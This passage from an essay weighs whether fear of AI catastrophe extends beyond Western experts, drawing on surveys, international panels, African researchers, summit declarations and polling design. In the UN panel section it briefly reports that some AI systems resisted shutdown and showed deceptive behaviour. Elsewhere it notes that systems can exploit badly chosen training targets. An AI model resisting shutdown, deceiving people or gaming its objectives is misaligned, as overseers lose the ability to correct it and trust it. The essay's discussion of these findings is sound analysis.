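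Surveys by other groups also found a range of opinion. In 2019, machine-learning researchers gave a median probability of 2% to an extremely bad outcome. In 2022, 36% of computational linguists agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of predicting world events, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while AI experts in the same project put it at 3%. Concern is common in all the expert samples, but the numbers vary with the group surveyed and how the questions are asked.

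None of the large international surveys gives a reliable figure for concern among researchers who work in China, India or Africa. The surveys drew on people who publish in English, often at the same conferences as their American colleagues. A random sample of computer science faculty in those places, surveyed in their own languages, would be a much better test of whether concern extends beyond Western technologists.

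### The International AI Safety Report

Panels can also avoid self-selection, because organisers can choose members for their expertise and nationality instead of their opinions. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, grew out of the British government's 2023 AI summit. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. More than 30 countries, including China, India, Kenya and Nigeria, nominated its advisory panel, along with the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations.

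The governments chose only the advisers, and the writers had the final say over the text. A nominee's name on the panel therefore doesn't mean that the nominee or the country agrees with every sentence.

The writers judged that the AI systems of early 2026 could not yet cause a loss of control, but were getting better at relevant skills such as working for long periods without supervision. They also reported that some experts find a loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to need attention now.

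That statement is much weaker than many of Bengio's own, but it is more useful for judging the claim that expert concern is broad. The writers had to describe the disagreement because people on both sides would read the drafts.

### The UN's scientific panel

The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, with 40 members. Shein (2026), in *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*, reports that the members came from more than 2,600 candidates across 140 countries. The Secretary-General proposed the members and the General Assembly appointed them, under rules that allow no more than two from any one country. Americans and Chinese can therefore each make up at most 5% of the panel.

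This is a far better geographical balance than any of the public warnings had. The selection isn't random, since candidates applied to assess the effects of AI, and people who find the subject overblown may not have applied. But candidates didn't have to fear a catastrophe to be selected.

The panel's Preliminary Report, released on 1 July 2026, warned that safeguards could not keep up with the growth of AI's capabilities (UN, 2026). Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reported findings that there is no scientific guarantee that AI will remain under human control and that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down. At the launch, Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, spoke of "growing evidence of deceptive AI behaviour". Le Poidevin quotes him as saying that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm, whether by itself or in the hands of malicious users.

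The lack of a guarantee is easy to agree on because, like the extinction statement, it implies no particular probability. The finding about shutdown is a more specific claim about existing systems, which other researchers can check. It doesn't show how often such resistance would occur outside a test, or whether it would ever matter. So the panel's report is good evidence that a geographically balanced group considers loss of control a legitimate scientific concern, but not that its members expect it to happen.

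The report's other themes include the economy, human rights and democracy, culture and child safety (UN News, 2026). This at least partly shows where a balanced group would place catastrophe on the agenda, which is alongside these other subjects. A full report is due in 2027.

The balance among members doesn't extend to the leadership. Bengio, an IDAIS convenor and a signer of the extinction statement, leads both bodies, and his co-chair at the UN is Maria Ressa, who announced the call for AI red lines. Citing the warnings and the panels as separate signs of international concern therefore counts some of the same people several times. But the UN panel elects its own co-chairs, so members from every region were willing to have someone well known for his concern about AI speak for them.

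Disagreements among the UN panel's 40 members are harder to identify because they issue a joint report. Their public remarks differ in emphasis. In UNRIC's *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*, panel member Mennatallah El-Assady talks about ethics, trust and ways of marking content as AI-generated, subjects far from Bengio's warning about deceptive machines. Both could sign the same report without either having persuaded the other. If the panel asked each member for a private estimate of the risk and published the spread without names, outsiders could see how much the members agree.

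## Looking for the concern outside the scientific elite

Nearly everyone cited so far, from the IDAIS signers to the members of the UN panel, is an established expert. A critic can therefore accept that concern about AI catastrophe has reached Beijing and São Paulo, but reply that it has spread only within an international elite whose members attend the same conferences and often the same universities. On this view, adding more experts to the list would only show how well connected the elite is.

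The test is to look for concern where an elite network is unlikely to have spread it. The critic's case would be weaker if the concern had arisen at institutions with little prestige and few ties to Western AI safety groups, or among people who gain nothing from making AI research seem important, such as nurses or bus drivers. It would be stronger if most of the worried people outside the West had learned the subject at Harvard or Cambridge. Researchers in Africa have written about AI catastrophe at some length, and they disagree about it.

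### The ILINA Program

The ILINA Program in Nairobi runs seminars and fellowships for African researchers starting out in AI safety. Its coordinator, the lawyer Cecil Abungu, accepts that AI could cause a catastrophe. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) called it a "well-grounded" concern that scaling up current methods would create AI with goals unlike our own. They asked what the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America (the Global South) could do about it.

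A year later, *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda et al., 2024) gave six reasons for those countries to worry. Companies might automate the office and factory work that poorer countries sell to richer ones. AI might also make wars deadlier, help repressive governments stay in power, manipulate people, and further marginalize local cultures. The sixth reason is that nobody has found a foolproof way to make the most advanced systems act on good values, which could cost many lives, "possibly up to human extinction".

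The first five arguments depend on local facts, such as weak state institutions and frequent armed conflict, and a researcher in California might well have missed them. The sixth, about extinction, is the one people make in Berkeley. The paper's introduction lists only the other five dangers.

Abungu has close ties to Western institutions. According to LawAI's *Cecil Abungu*, Abungu has a first degree from Strathmore University in Nairobi and a master's from Harvard, and is now a doctoral student at Cambridge. Abungu is also an affiliate of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Jaan Tallinn, an IDAIS donor, helped to found. Marie Victoire Iradukunda, the other lead author of the 2024 paper, was studying at Harvard and held a fellowship with its AI safety student group. In 2025, one of the topics ILINA suggested to its research fellows was how to get governments in the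 Global South "to be more concerned about the existential risks" of advanced AI, which suggests that those governments were not already worried.

All this fits the critic's account, but it doesn't make ILINA's researchers insincere. Money is an unlikely motive, since a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The AI Safety Conversation Is Missing 1.4 Billion People*, describes AI safety in Africa as a field with almost no funding, where the people working on it "can be counted on two hands". ILINA is good evidence that some African researchers take extinction seriously, though it does little to show that they would have done so without Western contact.

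### Catastrophe on the scale of a small economy

Anthropic and OpenAI set the threshold for the worst harms at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) propose a threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or damage equal to 5% of a country's annual GDP. They compare the effects of a $200 billion disaster on Kenya and Britain, and note that São Tomé and Príncipe has the smallest economy in Africa.

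| Country | Annual GDP | Size of a $200 billion loss | 5% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | $3.6 trillion | 6% of GDP | $180 billion |
| Kenya | $130 billion | 1.5 times GDP | $6.5 billion |
| São Tomé and Príncipe | $822 million | 243 times GDP | $41 million |

A company that looked only for losses above $200 billion could miss a failure that destroyed a full year of Kenya's income.

Ireri and colleagues also expect different causes. In their account, disaster happens when a hazard meets a weakness in a system that people depend on. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. In January 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. A model that passed its tests in a well-staffed hospital could do much more damage in a clinic where nobody has time to check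 its advice. They draw a comparison with the campaign to eradicate malaria in the 1950s and 1960s, which used much the same method everywhere. It worked in many regions but failed in Africa, where health systems were too weak to support it.

This is a sensible definition for people who test AI systems. But Ireri and colleagues chose 5% partly because a country could probably recover from such a loss, so someone can worry about a disaster of that size without fearing the collapse of a society, let alone extinction. That worry shouldn't count as support for the 2023 extinction statement.

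On AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, however, Ireri and colleagues agree with researchers elsewhere. They looked for a specifically African way for this to happen and concluded that there isn't one, because the mathematics of training and the main model designs are the same everywhere. A system that learns to exploit a badly chosen target will do so "whether deployed in Lagos or London". African data differ, but they see this as one case of the general problem that flaws show up when a system meets conditions unlike those it was trained on.

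Researchers in Nairobi could test that argument by looking for failures that occur in African languages and conditions but that English-language tests miss. They might find evidence that nobody in San Francisco has, which would be far more valuable than another signature.

### Other meanings of loss of control

Other African researchers mention catastrophe but rank it well below other risks. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams et al., 2025), whose 25 authors include Abungu, divides the risks into immediate ones and remote, "potentially catastrophic" ones. Most of the paper is about rigged elections, surveillance, lost jobs, and dependence on American and Chinese companies for computing.

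One of their headings does include "loss of control". The text under it is about autonomous weapons without rules, armed groups that might capture AI-enabled equipment, mercenaries such as the Wagner Group, and terrorists who use open models for propaganda. In these cases people lose control of a weapon to other people, and the AI system has no goals of its own. Anyone who searched African papers for the phrase would overestimate how many express Geoffrey Hinton's fear.

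Dependence on foreign systems is the other common redefinition. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, argue that most countries have to adopt technology designed for other places, under rules they didn't write. They report that the African Union's 2024 AI strategy lists four groups of risks: environmental harm; harm to African values, including misinformation and the erosion of local knowledge; biased systems and poor data protection; and wider problems such as unemployment and unequal access.

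Dependence resembles loss of control in that a country relying on a foreign system may be unable to change it or do without it. But the company that owns the system still can. A government could end its dependence by buying from a local supplier without becoming any safer from loss of control.

Liz Orembo of the think tank Research ICT Africa, who helps to write Kenya's AI policy, objects to the global safety agenda's priorities. Orembo (2026) writes in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* that the agenda is "increasingly measuring one category of risk while overlooking others". This is the agenda reading of the privilege charge, and showing that many Kenyan lawyers worry about AI catastrophe would not answer it.

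### Critics of the catastrophe debate

Chinasa Okolo, a researcher who founded the consultancy Technecultura, made a similar complaint in *A new writing series* (Okolo, 2025), published by the Washington think tank Brookings. She said that debates about AI safety had "disproportionately focused on speculative existential risks" and played down harms that were already happening. In October 2025 she gave the keynote at the launch of an AI safety hub in Cape Town and said that Western approaches often leave out the realities of life in the Global South (TechAfrica News, 2025).

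A few months later, Okolo co-wrote the paper with Ireri and colleagues that treats AI with the wrong goals as a danger to people everywhere. She therefore seems to object to the priority that catastrophe gets, not to the idea that it could happen.

Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist, goes further. In eolas Magazine's *Ensuring responsible and ethical design for AI*, she said that people too often portray AI as "autonomous, intelligent, even god-like", a picture she rejects. If she is right that AI isn't autonomous, it can hardly escape control. Her doubts about what AI can do have become less convincing as the systems have improved, but most of her criticisms don't depend on them. When Goudarzi (2025) interviewed her for *AI for good, with caveats*, her concerns included the energy and water that data centres use, the personal data that companies take without asking, and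 the low pay of the people who label data and moderate content. She also criticised large technology companies for supplying armies.

Birhane wants an end to large general-purpose AI and favors small models that communities build and manage themselves. People who want to ban superintelligence would stop some of the same projects, but for a reason she rejects.

The anthropologist Payal Arora comes closest to the original privilege charge. *'Fear is a privilege'* (Abdelsattar, 2025) quotes her in its title and reports her view that pessimism is a luxury. In fieldwork in countries including India, Brazil and Namibia, she found young people using AI to learn, make films and start businesses. Mobile data in India used to be very expensive and is now among the cheapest in the world, so people there have seen technology improve their lives. She says Westerners think more about what they could lose.

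This plausibly explains a difference in mood, but it is little evidence about whether people would lose control of AI. A young film-maker in Manila can be right that AI is useful without having any view on whether a much more powerful system would obey people. Having little to lose may make someone more willing to take a risk, but it doesn't help them estimate how large the risk is.

Birhane and Arora also disagree with each other. Arora admires optimism about AI as hope, but to Birhane it can look like the result of successful advertising. Birhane said in AI Now Institute's *AI for Good* that it is sometimes "really scary" how readily some African governments believe that AI will make the continent prosperous.

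All three critics are Western by the affiliation rule used earlier to count signers. Okolo's consultancy is in Washington, Birhane teaches at Trinity College Dublin, and Arora is a professor at Utrecht with degrees from Harvard and Columbia. Anyone who discounts ILINA because of its coordinator's Harvard degree should discount Arora for the same reason. Western ties don't determine what people conclude, although they may affect which questions people take up and whether anyone abroad hears their answers.

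### Asia and Latin America

Other regions also have organisations devoted to AI safety. Okolo mentions AI Safety Asia, which trains civil servants and does policy research, as well as impactRIO in Brazil and AI Safety Colombia, which run courses and events. India set up a government AI safety institute in January 2025.

The proposals she describes from these regions are mostly about participation and proper testing. Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon wanted evaluations in Southeast Asian languages, better infrastructure and more public involvement. Maia Levy Daniel wanted Latin American countries to develop technical safety measures and rules that suit local conditions. Someone who thinks AI could never cause human extinction could still support all of these proposals, so the proposals are closer to the African redefinitions than to the extinction statement.

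It is also unclear how separate these groups are from the international network. When Brookings (2025) introduced the contributors at a public event, the speaker for Southeast Asia was Kraprayoon, a manager at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. The speakers at the launch of a research network on AI safety in the Global South included the founder of the Digital Futures Lab in India, a professor from IIT Madras and Kenya's technology envoy, as well as a vice president of Microsoft and an officer of the Gates Foundation (Digital Watch, *Towards a Safer South*).

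Newspapers can also mislead anyone looking for local opinion, because they sometimes run commentary from abroad. *AI's greatest risk* (2025) appeared in the Inquirer, a leading Philippine daily, but the text came from China Daily and its author teaches at Tsinghua. It argued that defining the risks of AI had become a contest between great powers.

### What African governments say

Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, read 35 speeches, press releases and statements issued by ten African governments and the African Union between 2023 and 2026, as well as the AI strategies of thirteen countries and the Union. They rated each document on how much it stressed development and how much it stressed safety.

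Every strategy scored high on development, but six of the thirteen countries, including Egypt and Senegal, scored low on safety. When governments discussed dangers, they nearly always meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybercrime or jobs, and paid little attention to very capable AI. Morocco went furthest in discussing the risks of advanced systems. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, expressed the more common attitude in 2026: "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI".

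The ratings are two researchers' judgements, and they depend on which documents are read. Ethiopia, for example, scored medium to high on safety for its strategy but low for its speeches. Ministers also tend to talk about AI at events meant to attract investment, so their silence is weak evidence of their private views. Still, if fear of AI catastrophe had arisen independently in many African governments, some sign of it should have appeared in 35 statements.

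One explanation is that governments can fund AI safety only after they have paid for hospitals and power stations. Iluobe and Selvan think this is partly right, but they point out that some of the harms are already happening and that large technology companies influence what governments regard as important. That influence complicates the critics' claim that rich foreigners export their fear of AI, because rich foreigners with products to sell also export optimism about it.

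The network reached even Iluobe and Selvan, who thank people they met at an effective altruism conference in London for inspiring further thoughts on the subject.

### The New Delhi summit

In February 2026, India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Nolan (2026) notes in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that the summit was the fourth in a series of global summits that began at Bletchley Park in England, and the first in the Global South. It was a chance to see how much attention catastrophic risk would get when a developing country set the agenda.

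The concern hardly featured in the final declaration, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published. The text starts with affordable access to computing and goes on to economic growth, science, skills and energy use. A short section on "secure and trusted AI" recognises the importance of voluntary measures by industry, says that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important, and mentions a voluntary platform for sharing tools and benchmarks. The declaration never uses the words "risk", "safety" or "harm", and it doesn't mention catastrophe, extinction or losing control.

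Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes how the global agenda has shifted from safety towards adoption and development. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) calls the summit's declaration a bold start with "gaping silences".

The list of endorsers doesn't support the conclusion that the Global South regards catastrophe as a foreign priority. Ninety countries endorsed the text, including the United States, Britain and China, as did the European Union and a UN fund for agriculture. The change had also begun in a rich country. Brookings' *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* says that the Paris summit of 2025 emphasised innovation and treated regulation as a possible obstacle, while an African summit in Kigali the same year was optimistic about technology and gave less attention to systemic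 risk.

By contrast, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration warned of potentially catastrophic harm from the most advanced models. India, Kenya, Rwanda and Brazil signed it, and all four also endorsed the New Delhi text. Governments often accept whatever the host has drafted if it commits them to nothing, so neither document is good evidence of what they fear.

### What public opinion can show

Ministers and researchers are all elites of some kind, so ordinary people are a better test of whether the fear of losing control of AI comes from computer scientists' self-importance. Bus drivers in Lima and shopkeepers in Dhaka gain no status from thinking that AI is momentous. If many of them shared that fear, self-importance would be a poor explanation for it. The open survey that Zeng Yi helped to run in China found more worry outside the AI field than inside it, but its participants can't be taken to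 represent the Chinese public.

To compare concern about AI catastrophe across countries, polls need to ask about losing control of AI. Many instead ask whether AI makes people nervous or excited, or whether it will do more good than harm, and the answers also reflect feelings about jobs, fake videos and economic growth. Arora mentions statistics showing that Americans and Europeans are more sceptical about using AI, but people may avoid a chatbot because it makes mistakes. A better poll would ask how likely people think it is that humans will become unable to stop an AI system and, separately, how much their government should do about it. A single question about hope or fear would miss people who, like many in the Chinese survey, are worried about AI but still want to develop it.

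The sample matters as much as the wording. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that only 27% of people in low-income countries have access to the internet. An online poll there would miss nearly three-quarters of the population and over-represent educated city dwellers, who are closest to the elite. Interviewers would have to visit or telephone people, and would need a translation of "control" that nobody could take to mean censorship.

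Even a perfect poll would be much better evidence about who worries than about whether they are right. Suppose it found that most people in a poor country with few AI researchers feared losing control of AI. If an elite position produces the fear, that result is unlikely, with a chance of perhaps 0.2. If something else produces it, the chance might be 0.6. (These numbers are invented.) Starting from even odds, the poll would raise the probability that the elite explanation is wrong from 50% to 75%:

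0.6 / 0.2 = 3, or odds of three to one

Now use the same poll to judge the danger itself. People could easily be afraid even if the danger were small, because they have seen *The Terminator* or heard Elon Musk on the news. The chance of the result might be 0.6 if the danger is serious and 0.5 if it isn't:

0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2

That raises the probability of serious danger only from 50% to 55%. To do better, the public would have to distinguish future systems that people can control from ones they can't, and hardly anyone knows enough to do that.

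A critic could also attribute public fear to films and news reports. If people in Lima are afraid because they heard about Hinton's warnings, their fear may only show that elite opinion has spread. Pollsters could check this by asking where people first came across the idea, and by comparing those who follow news about AI with those who don't. A poll that found little fear in India would support the claim that the worry is mostly Western, but it would be weak evidence that AI is safe.
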